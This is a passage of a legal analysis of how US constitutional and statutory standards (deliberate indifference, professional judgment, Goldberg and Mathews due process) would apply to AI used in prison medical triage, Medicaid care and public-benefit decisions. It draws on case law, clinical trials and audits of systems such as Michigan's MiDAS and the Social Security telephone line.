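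Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the Constitution should set a standard of care regardless of the staff's motives. He gave the example of an "overworked, undermanned medical staff" that routinely handed out painkillers when a proper examination would have revealed a treatable condition. His objection applies even more strongly to software, because a program that gave every prisoner with back pain the same advice would have no motives to examine.

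The prisoner's medical need must also be serious. According to *Your Right to Adequate Medical Care* in the Jailhouse Lawyer's Manual, courts usually consider a need serious if a doctor has said the condition needs treatment, or if it is so obvious that anyone would see the need for a doctor. A condition that only an AI program had detected might not meet either test until a doctor confirmed it.

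### An unopened email

The Supreme Court defined deliberate indifference more exactly in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Federal officials had moved Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, into the general population of a men's penitentiary, where she said another prisoner beat and raped her within two weeks. Justice Souter wrote that an official is liable only if he knows of an excessive risk and disregards it. The official must know the facts that point to the risk, and "he must also draw the inference". The justices refused to extend liability to risks that an official should have noticed but did not, because the Eighth Amendment forbids punishments and they did not consider overlooking a danger to be punishment.

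An official can't escape liability just by claiming ignorance. A jury may infer that he knew of a risk because it was obvious. He is also liable if he strongly suspects a danger and avoids confirming it. Souter's example was an official who knows that staff are giving every prisoner a flu shot with the same needle, but won't listen to a subordinate he expects to explain the danger. The official need not know which prisoner will be harmed. He is not liable, however, if he responds reasonably to the risk, even if the harm still occurs.

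Under *Strickland*, a lawyer's ignorance can make his work deficient, as the Supreme Court held when Anthony Ray Hinton's lawyer didn't know that he could get more money for an expert. A prison doctor, by contrast, can use his ignorance of a patient's danger as a defence. Judge Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit wrote that the standard for these claims had "bedeviled" his court for most of three decades, before the full court reaffirmed that a prisoner must prove what the official actually knew.

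A recent case about an unread email attachment resembles the problem of a warning that only software has seen. In May 2020 Chasity Congious was 37 weeks pregnant in a Texas county jail. Her obstetrician noted that she had trouble expressing her symptoms and might not recognise labour, and recommended inducing the birth between 39 and 40 weeks. Aaron Shaw, the jail's medical director, read the notes and agreed. Four days after that examination, at 7:29 on a Sunday morning, the jail emailed its daily infirmary report to about two dozen people, including Shaw, according to the television station WFAA. An attachment recorded that Congious had refused breakfast and had abdominal cramps, but Shaw did not regularly open the attachments. About an hour and a half later, staff found that she had given birth alone in her cell. The baby was stuck in her trousers and died ten days later.

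In *Congious v. Shaw* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ruled for Shaw. Judge Smith explained that Shaw did not know of a substantial risk, mainly because nothing showed that he had opened the email before the birth, and receiving it did not count as knowing what it said. Judge Wiener disagreed, because he thought a jury could find that Shaw knew of an obvious risk from the obstetrician's notes alone. But he still voted for Shaw, because Congious had found no earlier case clearly establishing that such conduct was unconstitutional. Without such a case, officials have qualified immunity, a defence that protects them from paying damages in new situations. Many officials who use AI in medical care could raise it, at least for the first few years.

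Simard-Halm (2026), in *The Unknowns of the Knowledge Requirement*, argues that the test leaves prison health care in an incoherent position because it makes the constitutionality of care depend on officials' mental state and does not guarantee the care itself. *Congious* supports that criticism. If Shaw had opened the attachment and done nothing, Congious would have received the same care but had a much stronger claim. A rule about knowledge makes sense for deciding whether Shaw personally should pay, but it is a poor way to decide whether a jail's medical service is adequate.

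### People the state may not punish

People confined in state institutions without a conviction can invoke a different test. Nicholas Romeo, a man with the mental capacity of an 18-month-old, lived in a Pennsylvania institution. His mother's complaint said he had been injured at least 63 times in a little over two years. The trial judge told the jury to look for deliberate indifference. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), Justice Powell called that the wrong standard because it came from a case about punishing convicts, and the state had no right to punish Romeo. Courts should instead ask whether a professional actually exercised judgment. They presume that a qualified professional's decision is valid unless it departs so far from accepted practice that it cannot have been based on professional judgment.

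The Fourth Circuit (2021) applied this test to migrant children in a Virginia juvenile centre, many of them severely traumatised and harming themselves. The trial judge had found the centre's mental health care adequate because the children could get counselling and medication. The appeals court said the judge should have asked whether the centre had substantially departed from accepted professional standards.

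*Youngberg*'s lenient standard for doctors would be hard to apply to software. A footnote in the opinion defines a professional as a person competent to make the decision by education, training or experience. If an AI program changed a committed patient's dose on its own, the hospital could not easily claim that a professional had made the decision. If a psychiatrist compared the AI's recommendation with the patient's chart and agreed, the decision would probably get the usual presumption of validity. The hospital therefore has a legal reason to keep a doctor involved in each case, while a prison official sued for damages under *Farmer* may be better off if nobody reviewed the AI's recommendation.

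Courts disagree about which standard applies to medical care for people in jail awaiting trial. In *Kingsley v. Hendrickson* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a detainee who complains of excessive force need only show that the force was objectively unreasonable. Prison Legal News' *Advocating for Objective Standards in a Post-Kingsley World* points out that the justices did not say whether the same rule covers medical care. *Pretrial Detainees and the Objective Standard* (Lambroza, 2021) reports that some appeals courts ask whether an official should have known of the risk, while others ask whether he actually knew.

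Congious's lawyer, Adams (2026), asked the Supreme Court in August to settle the question. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* lists five federal appeals courts that used the objective test and four that used the subjective one. That count changed on 8 September, when the full Sixth Circuit switched from the objective test to the subjective one in *Poynter v. Shirley*, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). The suit was brought by a man whose cellmates had given him a traumatic brain injury. The majority thought the objective test had brought liability "perilously close to negligence".

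### When AI decides who sees a clinician

Suppose a state prison receives 1,000 requests for medical help each week and uses AI to sort them. The AI sends some to a nurse the same day, puts others on a waiting list and answers the rest with advice. One man writes on a Friday evening that his jaw and left arm ache. The AI marks his request as urgent, but nobody opens the queue until Monday, and he has a heart attack on Sunday.

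Under *Congious*, the staff who never saw the warning did not know of the risk. The software contained the information, but it is not an official, and Souter doubted that courts could sensibly look for a whole government body's state of mind. The result would differ for other patients in the same position.

| Patient | What he must prove | If nobody read the software's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted prisoner | An official knew of the risk and disregarded it | He probably loses against staff who did not see it, unless they knew of the danger some other way |
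| Jail detainee in the Fifth, Sixth, Eighth, Tenth or Eleventh Circuit | The same | The same |
| Jail detainee in the Second, Fourth, Seventh or Ninth Circuit | An official knew or should have known of the risk and acted unreasonably | He may win if a reasonable official would have read it |
| Committed patient | The decision was not based on professional judgment | The hospital can't easily say that a professional decided |

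The prisoner with the heart attack should probably sue whoever left the queue unattended. If a supervisor knew that urgent requests sat unread every weekend, she knew that some prisoner would eventually be harmed, and *Farmer* does not require that she knew which one.

A nurse who reads the AI's warning and closes it has seen the facts, but she can say she never inferred a serious risk from them because the AI is so often wrong. If four in five urgent alerts are false alarms, a jury might believe her. An AI that raises too many false alarms could therefore protect the staff who ignore it from liability.

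Guards might also rely on the AI. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) describes *Hehrer v. County of Clinton*, in which the Sixth Circuit ruled for jail officers who said they had reasonably deferred to the medical staff treating a detainee. A guard might make the same argument about software that had told a prisoner he didn't need an appointment. The argument would be weaker, because the software had read a short note and had not examined the prisoner. It would fail if the prisoner then collapsed in front of the guard.

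Now suppose the supplier disclosed before the sale that its AI misses 2 percent of urgent requests. If 50 of the 1,000 weekly requests are urgent, the AI misses about one a week, or 52 a year. The officials who bought it knew that it would leave some sick prisoners untreated. Whether they disregarded that risk depends on how many urgent requests the prison's nurses had been missing. If the nurses had been missing four a week, the AI would prevent about 156 misses a year, and buying it looks like a reasonable response to a known danger. If they had been missing one a month and the prison replaced them to save money, the purchase looks much worse.

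Whether the prison's response was reasonable also depends on what it did about the remaining misses. If the AI answers 600 requests a week with advice alone, a nurse who spent one minute reading each would need ten hours a week and might catch most of the mistakes. A prison that knew the miss rate and refused to pay for those ten hours would have trouble showing that its response was reasonable. The Jailhouse Lawyer's Manual cites a 1985 appeals court decision that a policy of inadequate medical staffing may raise a question of deliberate indifference, which supports the prisoner here.

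Errors that fall on one group are easier to challenge under *Farmer* than under *Strickland*. If a test showed that most of the 52 missed requests came from prisoners who write in Spanish, any Spanish-speaking prisoner could use the result, because the justices accepted that a person may face a risk that everyone in his situation shares. But the result helps only if someone has run the test and told the officials about it. The law thus gives prisons a reason not to audit the software they buy, because a prison that never measures its AI's errors knows less about them, and the rule against avoiding the truth covers only officials who already strongly suspect it.

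A prisoner who sues for a court order to fix the system, rather than for money, can avoid many of these obstacles. Under *Farmer*, judges in such a suit must consider what officials know and do when the prisoner sues and afterwards. Once he has given the officials evidence of the miss rate, they can't claim to be unaware of it. He doesn't have to wait until he is injured, and qualified immunity does not block such an order.

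Correctional doctors are interested in this kind of software. Ivens is the 2026 board chair of the National Commission on Correctional Health Care, which sets standards for the field. In *AI in Correctional Health Care*, he hopes that AI will help clinicians find urgent cases at intake and triage, translate remote appointments and identify people at risk of suicide. He and his board plan to examine these uses, and he gives no results from a working prison system. He also insists that no machine can build trust or offer empathy, so he appears to see AI as a tool. The knowledge rule would be especially hard to apply to suicide monitoring, because software that watched thousands of people could produce more warnings than the staff had time to read.

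### When the whole service fails

Judges can also find that an entire prison health service violates the Constitution. *Brown v. Plata* (2011) concerned California prisons that held about 156,000 people but were designed for just under 80,000. More than half of the psychiatrist posts and a fifth of the surgeon posts were vacant, and up to 700 prisoners at a time were waiting to see a doctor. The state had conceded that its medical care violated the Eighth Amendment. A judge appointed a receiver to run the improvements, but overcrowding kept undoing them. The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an order to cut the prison population to 137.5 percent of capacity within two years. The three judges who had issued the order estimated that it might reduce the population by as many as 46,000.

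The prisoners relied on failures across the system that together put sick people at substantial risk, and did not have to prove that any single delay was unconstitutional. Evidence about AI fits that approach much better than it fits individual lawsuits, because a judge or receiver can collect error rates from every prison and compare them with those of nurses.

A state facing such an order might offer AI as the remedy. In *Plata*, the lower court had rejected extra hiring as unrealistic because California could not fill its existing posts and lacked space for more staff. Software would avoid both problems, and if it wrote up notes and handled simple refills, doctors could see more patients. But a triage program would not shorten a queue of 700 prisoners by reordering it, and it could not replace a missing surgeon. Relief through the courts was also slow, since the suit over mental health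 care began in 1990, 21 years before the Supreme Court upheld the order.

### A promise that patients can't enforce

Outside custody, poor patients depend on statutes for their care. A state that joins Medicaid accepts conditions in return for federal money. It must cover certain services, provide them reasonably promptly, and let patients choose any qualified provider who will treat them. It must also pay providers enough that Medicaid patients can get care at least to the extent that the general population in the area can. This payment condition is closer to an equality standard than anything the Constitution requires for medical care.

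The Supreme Court has made these conditions hard to enforce. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), companies that cared for disabled people in Idaho argued that the state's payment rates were too low. The Court held, five to four, that providers could not sue over the rates, partly because Congress had assigned enforcement to the federal health department, which can withhold a state's money. SCOTUSblog's *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) reports that the Court held, six to three, that the Medicaid statute does not "clearly and unambiguously" give a patient a right to a specific provider. The Congressional Research Service's *High Court Rejects Private Challenges to Medicaid Provider Requirements* (2025) explains that patients and providers therefore can't use the main federal civil rights statute to challenge a state's exclusion of a provider that offers certain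 abortion services.

Some claims survive. In 2023 the Court let a nursing home resident's family sue under provisions that expressly referred to residents' rights. But if a state paid psychiatrists so little that few accepted Medicaid patients, and then offered those patients an AI therapist, lawsuits would be harder to bring. Psychiatrists could not sue over the rates after *Armstrong*, and patients who wanted a human therapist would have difficulty suing after *Medina*. The main check would be the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that supervises Medicaid.

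### Avatars for rural patients

Mehmet Oz, the head of that agency, said at a mental health event that "AI-based avatars" were the best way to help some rural communities and that AI could multiply doctors' reach at least fivefold, according to NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026). He also proposed robotic ultrasound for pregnant women. Software would report whether the baby was well, and no doctor would need to see the image. CMS later said he meant tools that would extend the reach of licensed clinicians, under clinical oversight, rather than replace them. That explanation fits poorly with the ultrasound proposal, in which software would do the clinician's main task.

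Carrie Henning-Smith, who co-directs a rural health research centre at the University of Minnesota, called it a two-tiered system. She objected that rural people would lose trust and continuity, and that officials would be testing unproven technology on communities with poor internet connections. One person online defended the idea as "better than nothing". Comparing it with no care is fair for some patients, because more than 190 rural hospitals closed between 2005 and early 2024, according to a count cited by NPR, or about a tenth of all rural hospitals. The comparison is less fair where a state could use the same money to pay a nurse.

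The Rural Health Transformation Program gives states $50 billion over five years, some of which they plan to spend on AI. According to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, Congress created the program to soften the effect of a law expected to reduce Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over a decade. Most of the AI in the states' plans is for office work such as charting, billing and referrals, but some would reach patients directly. Mississippi wants algorithms to guide ambulance crews' treatment decisions, and Kentucky will look into chatbots for health coaching.

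In its application, Utah expressed interest in funding its experiment with AI that handles requests to renew prescriptions. Under the plan the state announced with the company Doctronic in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's review. The AI would then substitute for a doctor, though only in a narrow task where a doctor has already chosen the drug. The most likely danger is that a patient's condition has changed since then and the patient doesn't mention it.

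States may not find out whether any of this helps. CMS told KFF Health News that it had no reporting requirements specific to AI, although it was working on a general form for progress and outcomes. Many applications mention tracking only how widely clinics adopt the technology. Vermont will require clinics that receive AI note-taking software to report how many clinicians and patients it serves, but not how much time it saves. Connecticut plans to record how often AI monitoring devices give accurate alerts, Texas will require figures on cost savings, and Wisconsin lists patient outcomes as a possible measure. Of these measures, only alert accuracy and patient outcomes would help a judge decide whether the care was adequate. Even an accurate alert helps a patient only if someone responds to it, as the prison example shows.

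### What clinical trials have found

A report from ARISE, a research group led from Stanford and Harvard, found that few studies of medical AI track what happens to patients, according to KFF Health News. A separate review found only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural health care from 2010 to April 2025. Evidence is stronger for particular uses elsewhere.

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI rated each scan's risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the others. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced reading work by 44 percent. A follow-up in 2026 found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. This is good evidence that AI can sort patients safely, but a radiologist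 still read every scan. The invented prison's AI, by contrast, turns some people away without a clinician reading what they wrote.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had an AI program that checked their decisions during the visit and warned them of possible errors. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Penda's clinics are a closer match for an understaffed prison than a Swedish hospital is, but the AI only advised clinicians and did not see patients.

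The closest thing to Oz's avatars is Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers tested in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, the chatbot's users improved by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 for those on the waiting list. The trial therefore compared Therabot with no treatment, which is what many rural patients and prisoners have, and is not evidence that it matches a human therapist. Research staff also read the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer. A state that offered the chatbot without those staff would be providing a service that the trial did not test.

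## AI in decisions about public benefits

Agencies increasingly use software to decide who keeps public benefits, to explain those decisions and to answer questions about them. When a state removes a patient from Medicaid, she no longer gets a therapist through the program, whether human or AI. The Constitution entitles her to notice and a fair hearing before an agency takes her benefits away. Unlike a prisoner suing over medical care, she doesn't have to prove what any official knew, so she can more easily challenge a mistake made by software alone.

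### The hearing in *Goldberg*

In the late 1960s, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before cutting them off and let them send a written statement to a senior official. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held, five to three, that this was not enough. Justice Brennan reasoned that a family wrongly cut off loses "the very means by which to live" while it waits, and has to look for food when it should be preparing its case. Before welfare payments stop, the agency must provide:

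1. timely notice that gives detailed reasons;
2. a hearing at which the recipient can speak, present evidence and question hostile witnesses;
3. permission to bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one;
4. an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the decision under review;
5. a decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with reasons.

Brennan wanted an oral hearing because many recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper. An AI that listened and asked follow-up questions might help them make their case better than a form does. Impartiality is harder to arrange. If one copy of an AI model ends a family's benefits and another copy hears the appeal, the second took no part in the first decision, but it may well repeat any mistake the first one made. The family also can't question a formula as it could question a caseworker, unless the agency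 discloses how the formula works.

Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that agencies would take longer to admit people to the rolls if they could not easily remove them. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court kept the *Goldberg* rule for welfare but refused to extend it to disability benefits. It wrote that *Goldberg* was the only case in which it had required something close to a trial. For other benefits, courts now use the three-factor *Mathews* balancing test.

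### The *Mathews* balance in numbers

Suppose a state's software ends benefits for 10,000 families a year, and 8 percent of those decisions are wrong. If a caseworker reviewed each decision before it took effect, the error rate would fall to 3 percent. Each wrongful termination costs a family $3,600, or $300 a month for a year, and each review costs $60.

Review would reduce wrongful terminations from 800 to 300, avoiding $1.8 million of harm for $600,000. The state would spend $1,200 for each mistake it prevents, so on these figures review is worth paying for whenever a mistake costs a family more than that.

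The result changes if the state has to keep paying everyone during the review. One extra month for the 9,200 ineligible families would cost $2.76 million, more than the harm avoided. In *Mathews*, the justices counted such payments as a cost, partly because the government seldom gets the money back. The state could avoid most of that cost by reviewing cases before the date it already planned to stop payments.

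A state might also review only the cases to which its software assigns the lowest confidence. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, and they contain 400 of the 500 mistakes that a caseworker would catch.

| Cases a caseworker reviews | Cost | Wrongful terminations prevented | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $600,000 | 500 | $1.8 million |
| The 2,000 uncertain ones | $120,000 | 400 | $1.44 million |
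| The other 8,000 | $480,000 | 100 | $360,000 |

Reviewing the uncertain cases is well worth the cost, but reviewing the rest costs more than it saves. A judge who relied only on this calculation would therefore let the state wrongly cut off 100 families it could have protected. Those families might have something in common, such as irregular wages that the software misclassifies with high confidence.

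The sum also leaves out most of what Brennan worried about. A family that loses $300 in March may lose its flat in April, and back pay won't restore the lease. The sum gives no value to being heard by someone who can change the decision. Counting these factors would favour more review, although the state could fairly reply that money spent on review is not available for benefits.

Above all, the state has to know the error rates. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed. The Court said that "bare statistics" rarely measure whether a process is fair. Appeals are also a poor guide to mistakes, because people who don't understand a decision often don't appeal it.

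### Three automated systems in court

Judges have already ruled on automated benefit decisions, though the systems were mostly formulas and fixed rules that few people would now call AI.

Idaho used a formula to set the yearly budgets of adults with developmental disabilities who received Medicaid care at home or in the community. Around 2011 the state cut many budgets without explaining why, and when recipients asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge made the state disclose it. The recipients' lawyers found that officials had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records before building the formula. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the cuts because the state's notices to recipients were inadequate. The following year the trial judge held that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process.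 He also required the state to ensure that recipients who couldn't manage an appeal had someone suitable to help them.

*K.W.* is the most useful of these rulings for anyone challenging AI, because the judge examined both how well the tool worked and what the letters said. But it is a trial court's decision, so other judges need not follow it.

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The algorithm sorted people into 23 groups, and many of them lost hours of care. Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who sued, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half, he said, it had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". The lawsuits also exposed errors in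 how the software handled conditions such as cerebral palsy.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's highest court upheld a temporary order against the state's use of an algorithm. The court relied on rule-making law, because the state's public notice had not said that the algorithm would replace nurses' judgment. It did not decide whether the algorithm was accurate enough or whether due process allowed it. A state could therefore satisfy *Ledgerwood* with a flawed algorithm if it gave proper notice and invited comments.

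Michigan's unemployment agency went furthest in removing people from decisions. From October 2013, its MiDAS system compared claimants' records with employers' reports and sent a questionnaire when they differed. Many claimants never saw it, because the agency posted it to online accounts they no longer used. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the debt.

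*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) states that the system accused nearly 40,000 people with an error rate of 93 percent, but that rate comes from the state's first review, which covered about 22,000 cases. A fuller review found errors in 85 percent of roughly 40,000 findings made by the software alone and in 44 percent of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap is not an exact measure of their contribution. But an agency with a 44 percent error rate in cases involving staff cannot defend its system by saying that a human was involved.

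The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages over violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million, after some of them had waited more than seven years.

These courts objected to formulas that had not been properly tested, unannounced changes, and accusations that people had no real chance to answer. None of them held that software may not decide a benefits case.

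### Florida's unreadable letters

The most important recent ruling on notices, *Chianne D. v. Harris*, did not concern AI. Florida had to recheck the eligibility of more than four million Medicaid recipients after a pandemic rule that kept them enrolled expired in 2023. According to the Florida Agency for Health Care Administration's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026), the state relied on a mainframe system it had used for 35 years. Caseworkers typed in a code, and the system printed a standard reason on the notice.

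Judge Marcia Morales Howard held a six-day trial and ruled against the state in January 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describe letters that split a family's result among several sections without explaining why. One section might list a child as ineligible when she still qualified under another category, and another might announce the end of benefits that were continuing. Some codes stated that people would keep receiving the "same type of assistance" when the state was moving them to a program that required them to pay a share of their medical costs. The state's witnesses could not give Howard a general rule for how the letters grouped family members. The National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* quotes her conclusion that the letters "border on the incomprehensible".

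Howard held that a state must give its reasons in enough detail for the recipient to judge whether the decision is accurate, and found that neither Florida's letters nor its other sources reliably gave people the reasons in time. Florida had argued that its letters gave the date coverage would end and explained how to appeal, and that anyone who wanted the figures behind a decision could call or visit one of 40 offices. When Chianne D., the lead plaintiff, called, staff did tell her exactly how much income they had counted, and in April 2024 they answered more than 444,000 calls. But the average wait that month was over 20 minutes, and a mother who reads that her child will keep the same assistance has no reason to call.

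The judge barred Florida from ending family-related Medicaid coverage because of income until it fixed its notices. *Florida Cites Costs In Seeking Pause On Medicaid Injunction* (Minsky, 2026) reported that the state complained of "extraordinary costs" because it would have to send individual notices to more than a million people. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the order. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026), people who had already lost coverage had to receive corrected notices by 1 May or have their coverage restored. The full headline of a July article, *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026), adds that the repair took only months under the court order.

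On 4 November 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld Howard's ruling. *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that before Florida ends people's coverage over income, it must now tell them which figures it used.

This rule would catch many AI errors. Suppose the income limit is $2,500 a month and a family earns $2,300, but software counts a teenager's summer wages twice and puts the total at $2,900. The mother can't find the mistake if the letter reads only "your income is too high," but she can if it lists each wage the software counted.

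A language model could write such letters clearly, in whatever language the family reads, and for very little money, which weakens any future complaint about cost. But the letter has to report the calculation that the agency actually used. If the model makes up a plausible explanation, the family may spend its appeal disputing reasons the agency never relied on. A state that ended benefits because of a machine-learned risk score would have more trouble complying, since the mother couldn't tell from a score of 0.83 which fact to dispute.

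### Whether anyone is owed help with a claim

*Goldberg* protects people who already receive benefits. In 1985 the Supreme Court said it had never held that applicants have the same protection, though several federal appeals courts have since extended it to them. Even a person entitled to a hearing has no general constitutional right to have someone explain the program, gather her documents or fill in her form.

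In *Walters v. National Association of Radiation Survivors* (1985), the Supreme Court applied *Mathews* and upheld a federal law that barred veterans from paying a lawyer more than $10 to handle a benefits claim. The limit dated from the Civil War era and lasted until the 1980s. Veterans' organisations provided free representatives who were not lawyers, and success rates on appeal were close: 18.3 percent with a lawyer, about 16 or 17 percent with the main organisations and 15.2 percent with no representative. A government that offered claimants an AI helper could cite *Walters*, especially if its success rates were similarly close. But the comparison has a weakness, which Justice Stevens's dissent helps to show. The $10 limit kept most lawyers from taking these cases, so nobody could learn what well-paid lawyers could achieve.

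Statutes and regulations often require more than the Constitution does. Federal Medicaid rules, for example, require states to help people who ask for assistance with an application or renewal. An agency that replaced its staff with a chatbot would have to show that the chatbot provided that help. After *Medina*, however, a claimant might struggle to enforce the rule in court.

A person who gets bad advice about benefits from a chatbot may have no remedy. In 1974 Ann Hansen asked a Social Security employee whether she qualified for a benefit. He wrongly said no and did not tell her to file a written application, so she didn't. About a year later, she learned of the mistake, applied, and asked for the payments she had missed. The Supreme Court ruled against her in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) because the law required a written application and the employee's mistake did not excuse her from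 it. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer today, the government would make the same argument, and it would probably win.

### Social Security's telephone line

That risk matters because many people now get their answers from a machine. Since August 2024, the Social Security Administration (SSA) has used a platform for its national telephone line with a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) counted about 94 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year.

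| What happened to the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| The call was abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

"Automation" includes ordinary telephone menus, so the first row is not a count of conversations with AI. For part of the year, SSA also counted each automated answer as a call, which may have inflated the total.

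The Social Security Administration served 65 percent more callers than the year before. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000. That rise was larger than the total increase, so by these figures employees handled roughly four million fewer calls than in the previous year. However, the earlier data came from a different system that the auditors did not check.

The number of employees available to answer the agency's phone line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 between October 2024 and June 2025, after the agency offered staff early retirement and other ways to leave. In July it began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the phones each day, and the average wait on hold fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The timing suggests that extra staff, more than better software, shortened the wait. The reassigned employees could not serve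 visitors in their own offices on those days, and the auditors did not examine what happened in those offices.

The published average also makes the service look faster than it was for many callers. SSA recorded a wait of zero minutes for anyone who accepted its first callback offer. In September 2025, when the official average was 7 minutes, callbacks took about an hour, and people who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes.

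These numbers don't measure whether the automated answers were right. In SSA's post-call survey, 87 percent of respondents said the agency had resolved their problem on the first contact, but SSA did not survey callers who dealt only with automation. SSA does review transcripts and collect comments on its website. Still, it would count a widow who accepted a wrong answer and hung up as a caller served, as it would have counted Ann Hansen.

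### The states' projects of 2026

From 2027, Medicaid and the food assistance program SNAP will apply stricter work requirements and recheck some people's eligibility more often, and states are using AI for some of the extra work. According to Axios, Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system to check eligibility for SNAP. New Hampshire is using Google's Gemini to simplify how people start an unemployment claim, and several states are introducing chatbots that answer Medicaid questions.

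The legal consequences of an error could differ between these projects. A New Hampshire claimant whose AI-assisted form leaves out a former employer might correct it before anyone decides the claim. In Florida, if the AI misreads a pay slip and the state stops a family's food assistance, the state has taken property and owes the family a hearing. If a Medicaid chatbot wrongly discourages someone from applying, she never receives a decision she could appeal, even though the chatbot seems the least dangerous of these tools because it decides nothing.

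Ho and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot that falsely told landlords they could reject tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers. Their own audit of state benefits chatbots also found weaknesses, and they found that states had seldom evaluated these tools rigorously.

Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, told Axios that states should try AI in small counties first and watch for sharp falls in eligibility. Such a trial would catch a system like Arkansas's, which cut care for thousands of people. A fall of half a percent would be much harder to notice, particularly in a year when the rules were also becoming stricter.

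### A right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four reasons for such a right and finds none sufficient. His argument is relevant to MiDAS because many people's first answer to it would be to require a human to make every decision.

Huq first considers accuracy. Human officials make many mistakes too, and where a machine makes fewer, a right to a human decision would mean more families wrongly cut off. He then considers people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. A machine can accept evidence and corrections from the person affected, while a hurried official may ignore her and then sign a standard letter. He answers the complaint that machines don't reason about individuals by pointing out that officials also rely on categories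 and can't always explain their own judgments. Last, he considers harm to people other than the one whose case is being decided, which he thinks can justify limits on particular systems but not a human decision in every case.

Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if about 20 percent of the cases it rates at 20 percent have the predicted outcome. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, for a system whose design and performance a court can examine for problems such as error and discrimination.

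His argument about accuracy is persuasive for routine arithmetic, such as adding up wages, but weaker when a case depends on whether to believe someone. Suppose a father says he missed an appointment because his daughter was in hospital, but has no papers to prove it. Brennan required an oral hearing partly because written submissions are a poor basis for judging credibility. Software might someday judge credibility well, but good results on wage records would not show that it could. *Goldberg* still binds lower courts. The Court did not say that the impartial decision-maker must be human, because the question had not come up in 1970. An agency that used AI to conduct welfare hearings would invite the first ruling on it.

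### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues argue that due process requires agencies to evaluate their AI systems. They start from the second *Mathews* factor, the risk of error. No agency can estimate that risk without measuring the accuracy of both its software and its staff, so they consider evaluation implicit in the test and conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process.

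They also point out that a benefits system handling millions of cases cannot depend on a few determined plaintiffs to reveal its faults. Human administration is not safe by default either. They report that agencies made nearly half of food assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. During the pandemic, unemployment claims in some states rose to as much as 33 times their normal level, and more than a third of applicants waited over a month for benefits during much of 2020. An agency that refused to use any AI could therefore also harm people by delaying their benefits.

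To show that evaluation is practical, the paper describes how the Internal Revenue Service assessed the answers on its taxpayer help line as it gradually introduced machine assistance. The Social Security Administration could do the same by calling its own line with questions whose answers it already knows.

Ho and colleagues disagree with Huq mainly about the role of staff. Huq sees no general objection to a machine that decides alone if it works well, while Ho and colleagues want technology to assist civil servants. They also note a nonconstitutional legal reason for caution. Federal rules require "merit staff", meaning civil servants hired on merit, to make certain benefits decisions, but leave states unsure how much of the work software may do.

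This reading of *Mathews* is reasonable, but courts have not adopted it as a general rule. The opinion's remark about bare statistics also suggests that the justices in 1976 did not expect numbers to settle the question. *K.W.* comes closest to adopting the reading, since the judge treated an unreliable formula as a due process violation.

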